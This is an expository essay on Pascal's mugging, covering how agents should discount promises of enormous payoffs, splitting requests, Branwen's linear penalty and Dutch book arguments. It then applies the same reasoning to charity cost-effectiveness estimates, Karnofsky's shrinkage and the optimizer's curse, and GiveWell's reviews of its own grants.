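Even if the discount is as large as Russell calculates, it is finite, and a mugger can always promise more. By contrast, Pascal should raise an estimate that is far below what he expected, because it is probably too low. He decides to refuse any mugger who seems unusually honest and give his wallet to those who seem most dishonest.

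## Splitting one large request into many small ones

A mugger who can't get the money by promising more can split the request into many small ones. Suppose the agent has refused to hand over $20 for the promise of a fortune. The mugger now asks for one cent, promises 1/2,000 of the fortune, and says he will make the same request another 1,999 times. The totals are the same, but an agent whose credence falls as the promise grows finds each small promise much easier to believe.

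Gwern Branwen describes this trick in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* (December 2009) and uses it to argue that credence should fall in exact proportion to the size of the promise.

### Branwen's case for a linear penalty

A superlinear penalty protects the agent from escalation, which a sublinear penalty does not, but leaves it vulnerable to the 2,000 small requests. For example, the agent with a = 2 in the power-law model gives a promise of $10,000 one chance in 1,000 of being kept. If the mugger asks for $20 and promises $2 million, the agent's credence is one in 40 million and the offer is worth five cents, so it refuses. If he asks for a cent and promises $1,000, its credence is one in ten and the offer is worth $100, so it pays. It keeps accepting such offers until it has paid the full $20.

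Branwen considers a repair in which the agent lowers its credence in the mugger's promise. An agent that gives a 2% chance to a promise of one dollar for one cent will accept, since the offer is worth two cents, but it will refuse if it lowers that chance below 1%. The mugger can then ask for a fraction of a cent and promise proportionally less. If the agent halves its credence after he breaks his word, he can come back and ask for half as much. This tactic works only while smaller promises keep getting more believable. If the agent never gives a stranger more than a 0.5% chance of keeping his word, however little he promises, it will refuse every request at 100 to one, and the mugger must offer better than 200 to one for it to accept.

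An agent with a linear penalty supposedly avoids both problems. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* states that the expected values of the small offers add up to the expected value of the large one, so the agent gives the same answer whether or not the request is split. The agent may still accept muggings if it starts out too trusting, but it becomes less trusting each time a mugger fails to deliver, so Branwen concludes that its losses are finite.

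In a 2010 online discussion, he described the choice of penalty as a choice of imperfections. He said that a linear penalty meant accepting the loss of a fixed amount to muggers, a superlinear one meant never missing a genuine offer, and a sublinear one meant never being fooled, though he added that the details needed some work. The essay's definitions imply the reverse for the last two, because an agent with a superlinear penalty distrusts large promises and an agent with a sublinear penalty eventually accepts them, genuine or not. Even with the labels swapped, "never being fooled" is too strong a description, because the agent has just paid out 2,000 cents.

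### The linear rule reverses too

Under a linear penalty, an agent can refuse one large request yet pay the same total in many small ones, which is the reversal that Branwen holds against the superlinear penalty. If the agent's credence in a promise of x is p = k/x, it values every offer at k and accepts when the cost is below k. With k = $1, it refuses to pay $20 for a single large offer, which it values at $1, but pays one cent for each of 2,000 small offers, which it values at $2,000 in total. This assumes that each promise is for more than a dollar, because the formula gives a credence above one for smaller amounts.

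A sublinear penalty also produces it. The table covers the three agents from the power-law model and a fourth whose credence doesn't depend on the amount promised. Each thinks a promise of $10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept, so each refuses to pay $20 for it. The mugger then asks for $1 twenty times and promises $500 each time.

| Penalty | One promise of $10,000 | One promise of $500 | Twenty promises of $500, valued separately |
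|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (none) | $10 | $0.50 | $10 |
| a = 1/2 (sublinear) | $10 | $2.24 | about $45 |
| a = 1 (linear) | $10 | $10 | $200 |
| a = 2 (superlinear) | $10 | $200 | $4,000 |

Only the agent with no penalty refuses the small requests too. Its valuations are additive, as Branwen wanted, but it is the easiest of the four to beat by escalation.

With linear utility and no probability weighting, splitting an offer into n pieces multiplies its total value by n^a. Escalating it, by promising n times as much for the same price, multiplies its value by n^(1−a). The two exponents add up to one, so no value of a makes both zero. A steeper penalty makes escalation less effective and splitting more effective by the same amount. At a = 1, the mugger gains nothing from escalation but a full factor of n from splitting.

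Changing the utility function doesn't help either. In the general model, if the agent measures the cost with the same utility function as the payoff, splitting improves the offer by a factor of n^(ag), which doesn't depend on b.

Branwen may have had a different rule in mind. He writes that an agent with a constant of 0.9 would accept no muggings and one with a constant of 1.1 would accept them. That makes sense only if the constant is a pure number compared with 1, rather than a sum of money compared with the cost. On this reading, the agent's credence depends on the promised multiple, x/c. A request for $20 with a promise of $2 million and a request for one cent with a promise of $1,000 both promise 100,000 times the cost, so the agent gives them the same credence and the same answer.

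Like every rule that depends only on the multiple, this one has no reversal. Splitting leaves x/c unchanged, whether credence falls with x/c, its square root or its square. Splitting is therefore an objection to all three penalties if credence depends on the promised sum, and to none of them if it depends on the multiple. A linear penalty needs a separate argument, such as Hanson's that only a few people can decide the fate of many.

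### How much a liar can take

Branwen's claim about limited losses is partly right. Suppose p = k/x, where k starts at $1 and the agent halves it after each broken promise. If the mugger keeps asking for one cent, the agent pays seven times. By then k is below 0.8 cents, so the agent refuses the eighth request, having lost seven cents instead of $20.

A greedier mugger would ask for as much as he could get each time. In whole cents, he would get 99, 49, 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1, for a total of $1.94. In general, the first payment is less than k, the second less than k/2, the third less than k/4, and so on, so the total stays below 2k however many times he asks.

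However, the agent must see each default before the next request. If every promise falls due tomorrow, the mugger can make all 2,000 requests tonight and collect his $20. He could also ask for 99 cents each time and collect $1,980. If he promises to pay in twenty years, he can keep making requests for twenty years before the agent sees a default.

The agent also has to lose trust quickly enough to limit its total loss. If k falls to half of its starting value after one default, a third after two and a quarter after three, the payments can approach k·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, but very slowly. With k = $1 and no coin smaller than a cent, the mugger gets less than $5. The lack of a limit does the agent much harm only if the mugger can ask for ever smaller fractions of a cent and is very patient.

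Branwen also lets the constant k rise, so that a mugger who really is "a Dark Lord of the Matrix" can prove himself with a small demonstration. A swindler can exploit this. If k doubles after each kept promise, he can borrow one cent and return two, and do this ten times. That costs him ten cents and raises k from $1 to $1,024, so he can then ask for $1,000 and disappear.

Halving can also make the agent give up on genuine offers. Suppose it correctly values the genuine $20 ticket, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning, at $100. After three losing tickets, its estimate falls to $12.50 and it stops buying, even though 97% of people who buy three tickets would lose every time. A losing ticket is very weak evidence that a lottery is bad, whereas a broken promise might be good evidence that someone is lying.

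How much the agent should learn from a default depends on what it believes about the mugger. If it thinks he keeps either all his promises or none, a single default is enough to show that he keeps none. If it is sure that each promise has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being kept, it learns nothing from a default about the next promise. A default could even raise the agent's credence in later offers. Branwen imagines a universe in which a perverse god sends out many muggers, exactly one of whom will deliver. If there are 1,000 of them, the agent should start with a credence of one in 1,000, and after 999 defaults it should be certain that the last mugger will deliver. He thinks this is a weak objection, because one can equally imagine universes in which the odds get worse with time.

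If credence depends on the multiple, the limit on losses disappears. Now p = k·c/x, so an offer is worth k·c, and with k = 1.1 the agent accepts any request. The mugger can ask for its life savings in his first request and promise to double them. After he vanishes, k drops to 0.55 and the agent refuses everything, but its savings are already gone. With k = 8 it would pay three times before refusing. Learning limits the number of payments, but only the agent's wealth limits their size. Branwen suggests that the starting constant doesn't matter because the agent will correct it, but with this rule any starting value above 1 can ruin the agent.

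A more general account of learning from broken promises comes from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent makes one choice per round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands:

- In the long run, the agent's own estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
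- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose refusing the mugger gives the agent a sure reward of 0.5, while one hypothesis predicts that paying him will yield 0.9. Paying always yields 0, so each test adds 0.9 to the shortfall. The agent can make the tests rarer, but it can never stop them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that where a sure 0.5 is always available, such an agent learns to earn at least 0.5 a round on average. It still loses 0.5 on each test, so its total losses have no limit, and this guarantee is weaker than the 2k above.

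In return, the agent learns to value a genuine random lottery at its expected reward, which the halving rule does not. The guarantee depends on the agent seeing each reward before it chooses again, and on the ceiling on rewards, which limits the loss from any single test to 1. The mugger who asks for everything in his first request would need only one test.

### The same answer to the whole and the parts

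One might still hope for a rule that resists splitting and behaves sensibly in other ways. For bare promises, backed only by the mugger's word, such a rule would meet two conditions. First, splitting makes no difference, so the agent gives the same answer to a request for c with a promise of x as to a request for c/n with a promise of x/n, for any whole number n. Second, a better promise for the same request never turns a yes into a no.

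Suppose the agent accepts at least one offer, such as paying one cent for a promise of $1,000. A request for $50,000 with a promise of $5 billion splits into five million such offers, so the first condition requires the agent to accept it. The second condition requires it to pay the $50,000 for any larger promise too. The same reasoning applies to any other offer it accepts. An agent that meets both conditions therefore either refuses every bare promise or will pay any sum it owns to a stranger who promises a high enough multiple.

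It makes little difference if the agent refuses bare promises and waits for a reliable witness. If the same two conditions hold for offers that a witness supports, a witness reliable enough to get the mugger one cent is also reliable enough to get him the $50,000.

Dropping the second condition lets the agent avoid this problem. Let m be the promised multiple x/c, and let credence be 10/m², capped at one. An offer that promises a high multiple is then worth 10/m times its price, so the agent accepts promises of less than ten times its money and refuses anything higher. Splitting the request doesn't change its answer, and raising an already high promise makes the offer less attractive. But a liar who promises to return five times the money gets a credence of 0.4, which makes his offer look worth twice its price. The agent would hand over its life savings on those terms. The rule therefore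 protects the agent only against liars who promise high multiples, and it also makes the agent refuse honest strangers who could have repaid it twentyfold.

### Judging the series as one offer

In all these examples, the agent treats each small request as if it came from a new stranger. But one man is making all 2,000 promises. If he is lying, he will break every one of them, and if he has the fortune and intends to share it, he will probably keep them all.

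An agent that believes the mugger will keep either all of the small promises or none of them cannot consistently apply the linear rule to each promise separately. With k = $1, it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each promise of $1,000 and 1 in 2 million to a single promise of $2 million. But it also believes that a mugger who keeps one small promise will keep them all, paying $2 million in total, so it has assigned two very different probabilities to the mugger paying that sum.

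This is the sort of inconsistency that a Dutch book exposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss, although each bet looks fair by that side's own credences. The splitting mugger doesn't quite have one, since he might pay. The entry quotes Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that the choices of somebody whose beliefs broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Ramsey's complaint fits the agent that refuses to pay $20 and then pays it in cents. But it is an objection to holding two credences in one event, and an agent can do that with a penalty of any shape. The complaint therefore doesn't favour the linear penalty.

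Accepting the parts and refusing the whole isn't always a mistake, however. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) uses the name Package Principle for the assumption that if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, it ought to pay X + Y for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes somebody with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might bet $2 on either of two wagers to try to win enough for a newspaper, but he won't take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Similarly, an agent could reasonably risk one cent on a stranger and refuse to risk the rent. An agent can also have good reason to accept many small bets and refuse one large one if it believes the small ones are independent. Buying 2,000 independent lottery tickets is safer than buying one ticket with 2,000 times the price and prize.

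The agent can prevent this by keeping a running total of what the mugger has promised. Before each payment, it works out how much the payment would add to the expected value of that total. Under the linear penalty with k = $1, the first cent buys a promise of $1,000, which is worth $1. A second cent would raise the total to $2,000 but make the mugger half as likely to pay, so the total would still be worth $1 and the agent stops after the first cent.

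The three agents with penalties in the table can do the same with the requests for $1. For the agent with a = 1/2, one promise of $500 is worth $2.24 and two together are worth $3.16, so the second adds only 93 cents and isn't worth paying a dollar for. For the agent with a = 1, the second promise adds nothing. For the agent with a = 2, raising the debt from $500 to $1,000 lowers its value from $200 to $100. All three agents therefore refuse the second request and lose $1 instead of $20.

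An agent that keeps a running total still grants a single request for a cent and refuses a request for $20, so it doesn't meet the first condition above. But the mugger no longer gains by splitting his request, because the agent remembers his earlier promises.

This also limits the agent's losses whether or not it sees any defaults. Each payment is smaller than the value it adds to the debt, so the payments total less than the debt's final value, which never exceeds k under the linear penalty. The agent therefore can't lose more than $1 to this mugger, even if he makes all his requests tonight. Branwen's description of a linear penalty as a willingness to lose a fixed amount is now correct.

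Keeping a running total is equally correct for a superlinear penalty. With a = 2, the debt is worth at most about $316, and no series of requests can take more than that. A sublinear penalty sets no such limit, because the mugger can always make the debt more valuable by promising more. A running total solves the problem of splitting for every penalty but doesn't change how any of them handles escalation, so splitting gives no reason to prefer a linear penalty to a superlinear one.

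The agent still has to decide which promises belong to the same series. When Hiller and Hasan have the mugger's colleagues walk into the alley with silent promises of their own, the mugger is in effect splitting his offer among people. An agent that keeps a separate total for each person would pay one cent to each of 2,000 accomplices and lose $20. If it suspects that they work together, it should count their promises toward one total. But if it counts every promise it ever hears toward one total, then under the linear rule it will pay strangers, including honest ones, at most $1 in its life. It has to judge how likely it is that two strangers are part of the same lie, and it can't work that out from a formula for p in terms of x.

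The requests are also evidence about whether the offer is genuine. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* advises an agent to think like a trader, because someone who accepts every bet at his own fair odds without updating will lose to the people who come to bet with him. A trader who sells at his asking price to an eager buyer would wonder what the buyer knows. Similarly, a stranger who wants to repeat the same bargain 2,000 times seems to value the cents he collects more than the fortunes he promises, so each request is a reason to trust him less.

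The same post warns that scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for many, can also expose people to a Dutch book. Suppose a donor would give $10 to save one child and also $10 to save a thousand. A charity that asked on behalf of the thousand children one at a time could collect $10,000 from him for an outcome he valued at $10. This doesn't depend on his credence, since he may be certain that the charity will save them all. He could protect himself as the agent does, by asking what each further donation adds to what he has already paid for, although he might then conclude that the thousand children deserved more than $10 all along.

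### Is there a deeper reason for proportion?

Branwen wants a better reason for the linear penalty than that it avoids some awkward cases, and he looks for one in the theory of computation. He reasons that the mugger could be running any computer program, and that one can rewrite each program so that it halts if the mugger delivers and runs forever if he doesn't. The fraction of muggers who will deliver is then the fraction of these programs that halt. That fraction is a version of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and no program can compute it exactly. He concludes that an agent can't state its credence before it hears the promise, and that any agent must make some mistakes about muggers. Designers can only choose which mistakes it makes, and he thinks the linear penalty leads to the least harmful ones.

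Commenters replied that this would count against every decision. Whether a friend will repay $10 also depends on what some physical system will do, and one could turn that system into a program in the same way. The difficulty comes from Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly, and isn't specific to muggers. It also remains after the mugger names his sum, because no general method can determine whether a particular program halts either. The agent can't avoid deciding, since walking away is also a decision.

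One commenter pointed out that an agent often doesn't need an exact probability. If it can show that the chance is below one in a thousand, it can refuse any offer of less than a thousand times the price. Branwen answered that the mugger would raise the offer. If the agent's upper bound is 1%, he would multiply the promise by a hundred. That works against an agent that fixes one bound in advance for every promise, which was Pascal's mistake in Bostrom's dialogue, but an agent can instead work out a new bound for each promise. Large promises still make approximation harder, because a tiny error in the credence can determine whether the agent accepts.

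People can also make sensible decisions about quantities they can't calculate. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure payoff of 0.6 and an option that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. The digit has a definite value, but computing it is probably infeasible. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so the only option it allows is to work out the digit. An agent that can't predict such digits better than chance should value the option at 0.5 and take the 0.6. Their agent learns to do this from experience with many such bets. So even if no agent can compute the true fraction of honest muggers, one can still have a reasonable credence that a mugger is honest, and nothing in the argument implies that this credence must fall in proportion to the amount promised.

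Branwen also tries, more tentatively, to show that a number's size and complexity are equal on average. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in ordinary mathematical notation, but other languages would need a very long one. He suggests that the average length of its description over all possible languages would be about 3↑↑↑↑3 symbols. It isn't clear how to average over infinitely many languages, since the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Even if the suggestion were right, it would lead to the wrong penalty, because Solomonoff induction would give a number n with an n-bit description a probability of about 2^(−n), which falls far faster than 1/n.

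## Charity estimates: how far to believe a claim of enormous benefit

A charity can usually support its claims with trials, costs and past results, whereas a mugger offers only his word. Donors still face a version of the mugging, because the largest claims often have the weakest evidence. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against donors who multiply several rough guesses to estimate the good done per dollar, then give to the charity with the highest estimate. These donors know the estimate may be badly wrong, but they treat it as the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

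Karnofsky imagines someone who is certain to save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but whose wild guess is that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Anyone who took the guess literally would let the child drown. Donors who take such estimates literally also give charities no reason to be open, since revealing problems would only lower a charity's estimated benefit.

### Averaging the estimate with a prior

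Karnofsky proposes combining the estimate with a prior, which is what the donor expected before seeing the estimate. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews, did this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher, although its raw average is lower. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate toward the prior, most strongly when the estimate is based on the least evidence.

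Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky measures reliability by the likely size of an estimate's error. He assumes that the donor's prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him, showed that Bayes's rule then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

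Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average donation then counts as 0, and a donation that counts as 1 does more good than about 84% of the others. If the estimate is X and its error has a standard deviation of σ,

adjusted value = (1 × 0 + X/σ²) / (1 + 1/σ²) = X/(1 + σ²).

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 9.9 if σ is 0.1, to 5 if σ is 1, and to about 0.1 if σ is 10.

### When a bigger claim counts for less

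Karnofsky then supposes that the error is as large as the estimate itself. His reason is that a back-of-the-envelope calculation has about the same chance of being worthless whatever figure comes out of it. With σ = X, the true value is zero or less about 16% of the time for every X, if one goes by the estimate alone. The adjusted value is now

X/(1 + X²).

The adjusted value rises to a maximum of 1/2 when the claimed benefit X is 1, then falls. For large claims, making X ten times bigger divides the weight on the estimate by about a hundred, so the adjusted value drops to about a tenth of what it was.

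This discount is much harsher than it may seem. A donor who says "there's a 99.99% chance that this is nonsense" still values a claim of X at 0.0001·X, which grows without limit as X increases. His discount is harsher than that of Karnofsky's formula only for claims below about 100. He values a claim of a million at 100, while the formula gives a millionth.

In the power-law model, this matches a superlinear penalty with a = 2. Unlike the fixed penalties for muggers, this penalty depends on the quality of the evidence, and the donor can reduce it by finding out more. Splitting doesn't avoid the penalty if X measures the good done per $1,000, as in Karnofsky's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, because splitting leaves X unchanged. But a charity with only rough calculations to show would do best by claiming to be one standard deviation better than average,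 whatever it really believed.

The result depends heavily on how fast the error grows. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the follow-up, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the adjusted value peaks at 1 when X = 2 and then falls as before. With the square root, it is X/(1 + X), which keeps rising but never reaches 1, much as under a linear penalty. If the error doesn't grow, the adjusted value rises in proportion to the claim, so the mugger can succeed by claiming a large enough benefit. Karnofsky answered that the error must grow in proportion to X for the chance that the estimate is worthless to stay the same. That seems right for a stranger's story, but less so for a charity that has counted the children it vaccinated.

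### The same calculation on a logarithmic scale

Charities often differ by multiples, with one doing ten or a hundred times as much good per dollar as another. A lognormal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, fits this better than a normal one. Let the logarithm of the value have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the median donation has a value of 1. Suppose also that the error on the log scale has a constant standard deviation τ, so that an estimate of a million is no more likely to be out by a factor of three than an estimate of ten. The donor now averages logarithms in the way he averaged values before:

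adjusted logarithm = s·ln X, where s = 1/(1 + τ²).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives an adjusted median of X^s, with s between 0 and 1. The table compares this with the normal case, using s = 0.5 (an error as wide as the prior) and s = 0.1 (an error three times as wide).

| Claim X | Normal prior, error equal to X | Lognormal prior, s = 0.5 | Lognormal prior, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
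| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 4.0 |

Only the trends are comparable, because the units differ. An average donation counts as 0 in the normal case, while a median donation counts as 1 in the lognormal case. The lognormal figures rise without limit, even when the estimate is very rough. Since X^s equals X multiplied by X^(s−1), this donor has a sublinear penalty with a = 1 − s. Anyone can therefore persuade him by claiming a large enough benefit.

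An agent that maximizes expected value needs the mean rather than the median, and the two differ for a lognormal distribution, as Guy Srinivasan pointed out in a comment on GiveWell's 2011 post. Here the mean is X^s·e^((1−s)/2), which is at most 65% above the median, so it follows the same trend.

Karnofsky maintains that his argument carries over to lognormal priors if one measures impact by the logarithm of lives saved. It does, provided that the error on the log scale, τ, also grows with the claim, X. If τ equals ln X, the adjusted median is 1.15 for a claim of 1,000 and 1.07 for a claim of a million. This assumes that an estimate of a million is typically out by a factor of about a million. In both models, whether escalation works depends more on how fast the error grows than on the shape of the prior.

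### Benefits that did happen

The shape of the prior matters more when a claim of enormous benefit is true. Carl Shulman, another commenter on GiveWell's follow-up, objected that a normal prior practically rules out benefits that have already occurred. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile would be 128 standard deviations above average, which has a probability below 10^(−3,500). A donor who held this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution had done much more good than ordinary charity.

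This seems to conflict with the formula, which gives a precise estimate nearly its full value because it assumes that errors also follow a bell curve and gross errors almost never happen. But real studies are sometimes botched or fraudulent. Suppose a study has one chance in a million of being badly wrong, and it finds a benefit ten standard deviations above average. The prior probability of such a benefit is about 10^(−23), so the donor should conclude that the study is wrong. Four independent studies with the same finding might change his mind, but he would need about 600 for the charity at 128 standard deviations.

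Shulman also derived what he calls a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from the prior. For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause an extinction like that of the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long and populous future, protecting it this cheaply was an immensely good use of money. But the prior rules out any use of money being that good. A donor who accepts it could therefore deduce, without investigating, that humanity will soon die out or stagnate, which is absurd. The physicist's colleague who had to reject the dark energy equations was in the same position.

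Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior isn't reasonable for lives saved and said he had used it to keep the illustration simple. He thinks a lognormal prior is defensible. How well it fits past successes depends on its width. If one standard deviation is a factor of e (about 2.7), the probability that a charity is at least 100 times as good as the 90th percentile is about two in a billion. If it is a factor of ten, the probability is about one in 1,900, and ordinary evidence can overcome a prior that low. Ord thought even the lognormal assigned too little probability to the very best charities, and noted that it assigns none to charities that do harm.

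The width also affects what a donor should expect of an average charity. David Barry, a commenter on the 2011 post, started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was at the edge of the top 5% of charities. The average charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if one standard deviation is a factor of ten, or about $260 if it is a factor of 1.8. Two donors who accept the same estimate but assume different widths can therefore expect very different results from the next charity that approaches them.

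Karnofsky never claimed that large benefits were beyond belief, only that they needed better evidence. Suppose a donor has K independent estimates, each equal to X and each with an error of X. Averaging them reduces the error to X/√K, so the adjusted value becomes

X/(1 + X²/K).

The adjusted value now peaks at X = √K, where it equals √K/2. Four estimates raise the maximum adjusted value from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. The donor credits a claim at half its face value when K = X², which requires 100 rough estimates for a claim of 10 and a million for a claim of 1,000. A single measurement with an error of 1 would also justify crediting either claim at half its face value.

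Calculations about the same charity tend to share data and assumptions, so they aren't independent. Karnofsky therefore recommends checking a charity's story from as many angles as possible, more like an investigative journalist than an accountant.

Not every improbable claim needs this much support. If someone draws a random number between 1 and 10^100 and reads it out, listeners believe her, even though the prior probability of that number was 10^(−100). A mistake or a lie would have been no more likely to produce that number than any other. A charity's claim to be a thousand times better than its rivals needs more support, because careless calculations and dishonest fundraisers tend to produce large figures.

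### Choosing the best of many estimates

A donor can also go wrong when every charity is honest and every estimate is unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three charities all have a true value of zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so a donor who picks that charity should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows as the donor compares more charities, and with 30 it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

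The curse weakens when one option really is better, but more slowly than the original paper stated. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gap is one standard deviation of the error, the donor picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. If the gap is three standard deviations, the donor picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

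Shrinkage removes the bias if the prior is right. Suppose the true values of three charities vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in their estimates. The highest estimate then averages 1.20, but that charity's true value averages only 0.60. Under the formula, the donor halves every estimate, which brings the highest down to 0.60 on average. Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, but shrinkage can change the ranking when some estimates are less precise than others. For example, an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.

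One way to set the prior is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can draw information about it from the whole group of estimates. Smith and Winkler used this approach, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes. It suits a company that runs many similar experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind at Meta and found less bias than with existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

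Donors are worse off because it is unclear which prior they should use, and nobody has good figures for any of the candidates. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of everything people do to help others. He would rather rely on intuition, which draws on all of his experience, than on a formula that leaves most of it out. One commenter, Jonah S., replied that good causes may differ by many orders of magnitude and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. Intuition is also subject to the optimizer's curse because, as Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) observes, a donor who compares charities informally is still choosing the best of several uncertain options.

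### How GiveWell discounts its own estimates

GiveWell now shrinks the inputs to its calculations instead of the final figure, a policy it set out in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). Its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a figure for a whole programme is. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes by 10% a year. Nobody had replicated the result, and it seemed too large given the small effects on schooling, so GiveWell counts only 13% of it. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and makes little or no adjustment to the results of trials of preventive malaria drugs. The staff say they can't tell whether these adjustments bring their estimates closer to the truth, because they rarely observe the true values.

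Noah Haber, who won a prize in a contest for criticism of GiveWell's work, had proposed a different safeguard: work out a range of possible results for each programme and rank programmes by a low point in the range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would discount its estimates twice, since the inputs already reflect its doubts. The proposal would be even harder on long shots. A programme with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives saves nobody at the 20th percentile, so it would score zero however many lives were at stake. (Rules that ignore small chances altogether have the same effect.)

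### A genuine offer that GiveWell nearly refused

One of GiveWell's grants shows what a donor can lose by being too sceptical. New Incentives pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring their children to be vaccinated. When GiveWell made its first $17 million grant, it expected the money to prevent 4,300 deaths. In *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), it raised its estimate to 7,900, mainly because enrolling a child had cost about $20 instead of $40. At about $2,150 per death prevented, a request for $20 was a genuine offer with nearly a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a death.

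The grant was based on an estimate that it would be worth 11 times as much as giving the same money to poor people as cash. GiveWell later raised the estimate to 25 times. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), programme director Alex Cohen recalled that the programme had been "hovering around the bar" for funding and said that refusing it would have been a mistake.

If a donor with a bar of ten times cash had applied the lognormal rule with s = 0.5, taking cash as the median, he would have shrunk 11 to 3.3 and refused. The later figure of 25 would have shrunk to 5, still below his bar. With X/(1 + X²), the two figures become 0.09 and 0.04, so the higher estimate would have made the offer look worse. Both rules fail here largely because they treat 11 as a raw guess, when GiveWell's estimates normally include its scepticism already. A donor needs to know how much an estimate has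 already been discounted before discounting it further. Karnofsky's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* takes the riskier position that a less well-supported estimate deserves less weight even after a Bayesian adjustment.

The figure of 7,900 deaths is still an estimate. GiveWell had data on enrolment and costs, but it inferred the effect on mortality from older evidence, including an earlier trial of the programme.

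Other grants turned out worse. GiveWell expected part of a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria to prevent 2,200 deaths and now thinks the number is about 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin and more were already getting it than GiveWell had assumed. A grant of around $65 million paid for chlorine dispensers at water points, but only about a third as many people used them as expected, according to GiveWell's written recap of *Looking Back to Give Better*. The charity's own monitoring had suggested much higher use, but a separate study and independent surveys showed otherwise, and GiveWell did not renew the grant. A third estimate, for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, held up well. These cases are too few to show whether GiveWell has avoided the optimizer's curse, but they show that its errors can be large in either direction.

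### Grants whose effects are hard to measure

Some of GiveWell's grants are closer to long shots. Between 2016 and 2022 it gave $13 million to Results for Development, which advised Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government already wanted this increase and might have achieved it alone. GiveWell compared the antibiotic with medicines the project hadn't targeted, and found their supply had also grown, but more slowly. Officials in Tanzania also told a visiting researcher that the advisers had improved the government's forecasts of how much of the drug it would need.

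GiveWell concluded that the grant had probably been about as cost-effective as expected and decided to keep making grants of this kind. It accepts weaker evidence in these cases because a change in how a government works can outlast the grant. For new grants, it now relies less on detailed predictions of what the government will do and more on whether the advisers already have a good relationship with officials. This is close to Karnofsky's 2011 recommendation, since the extra evidence mostly comes from outside the calculation.

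Large donors have put a great deal of money behind well-supported estimates. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later it raised the sum to $1 billion, describing the increase as a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

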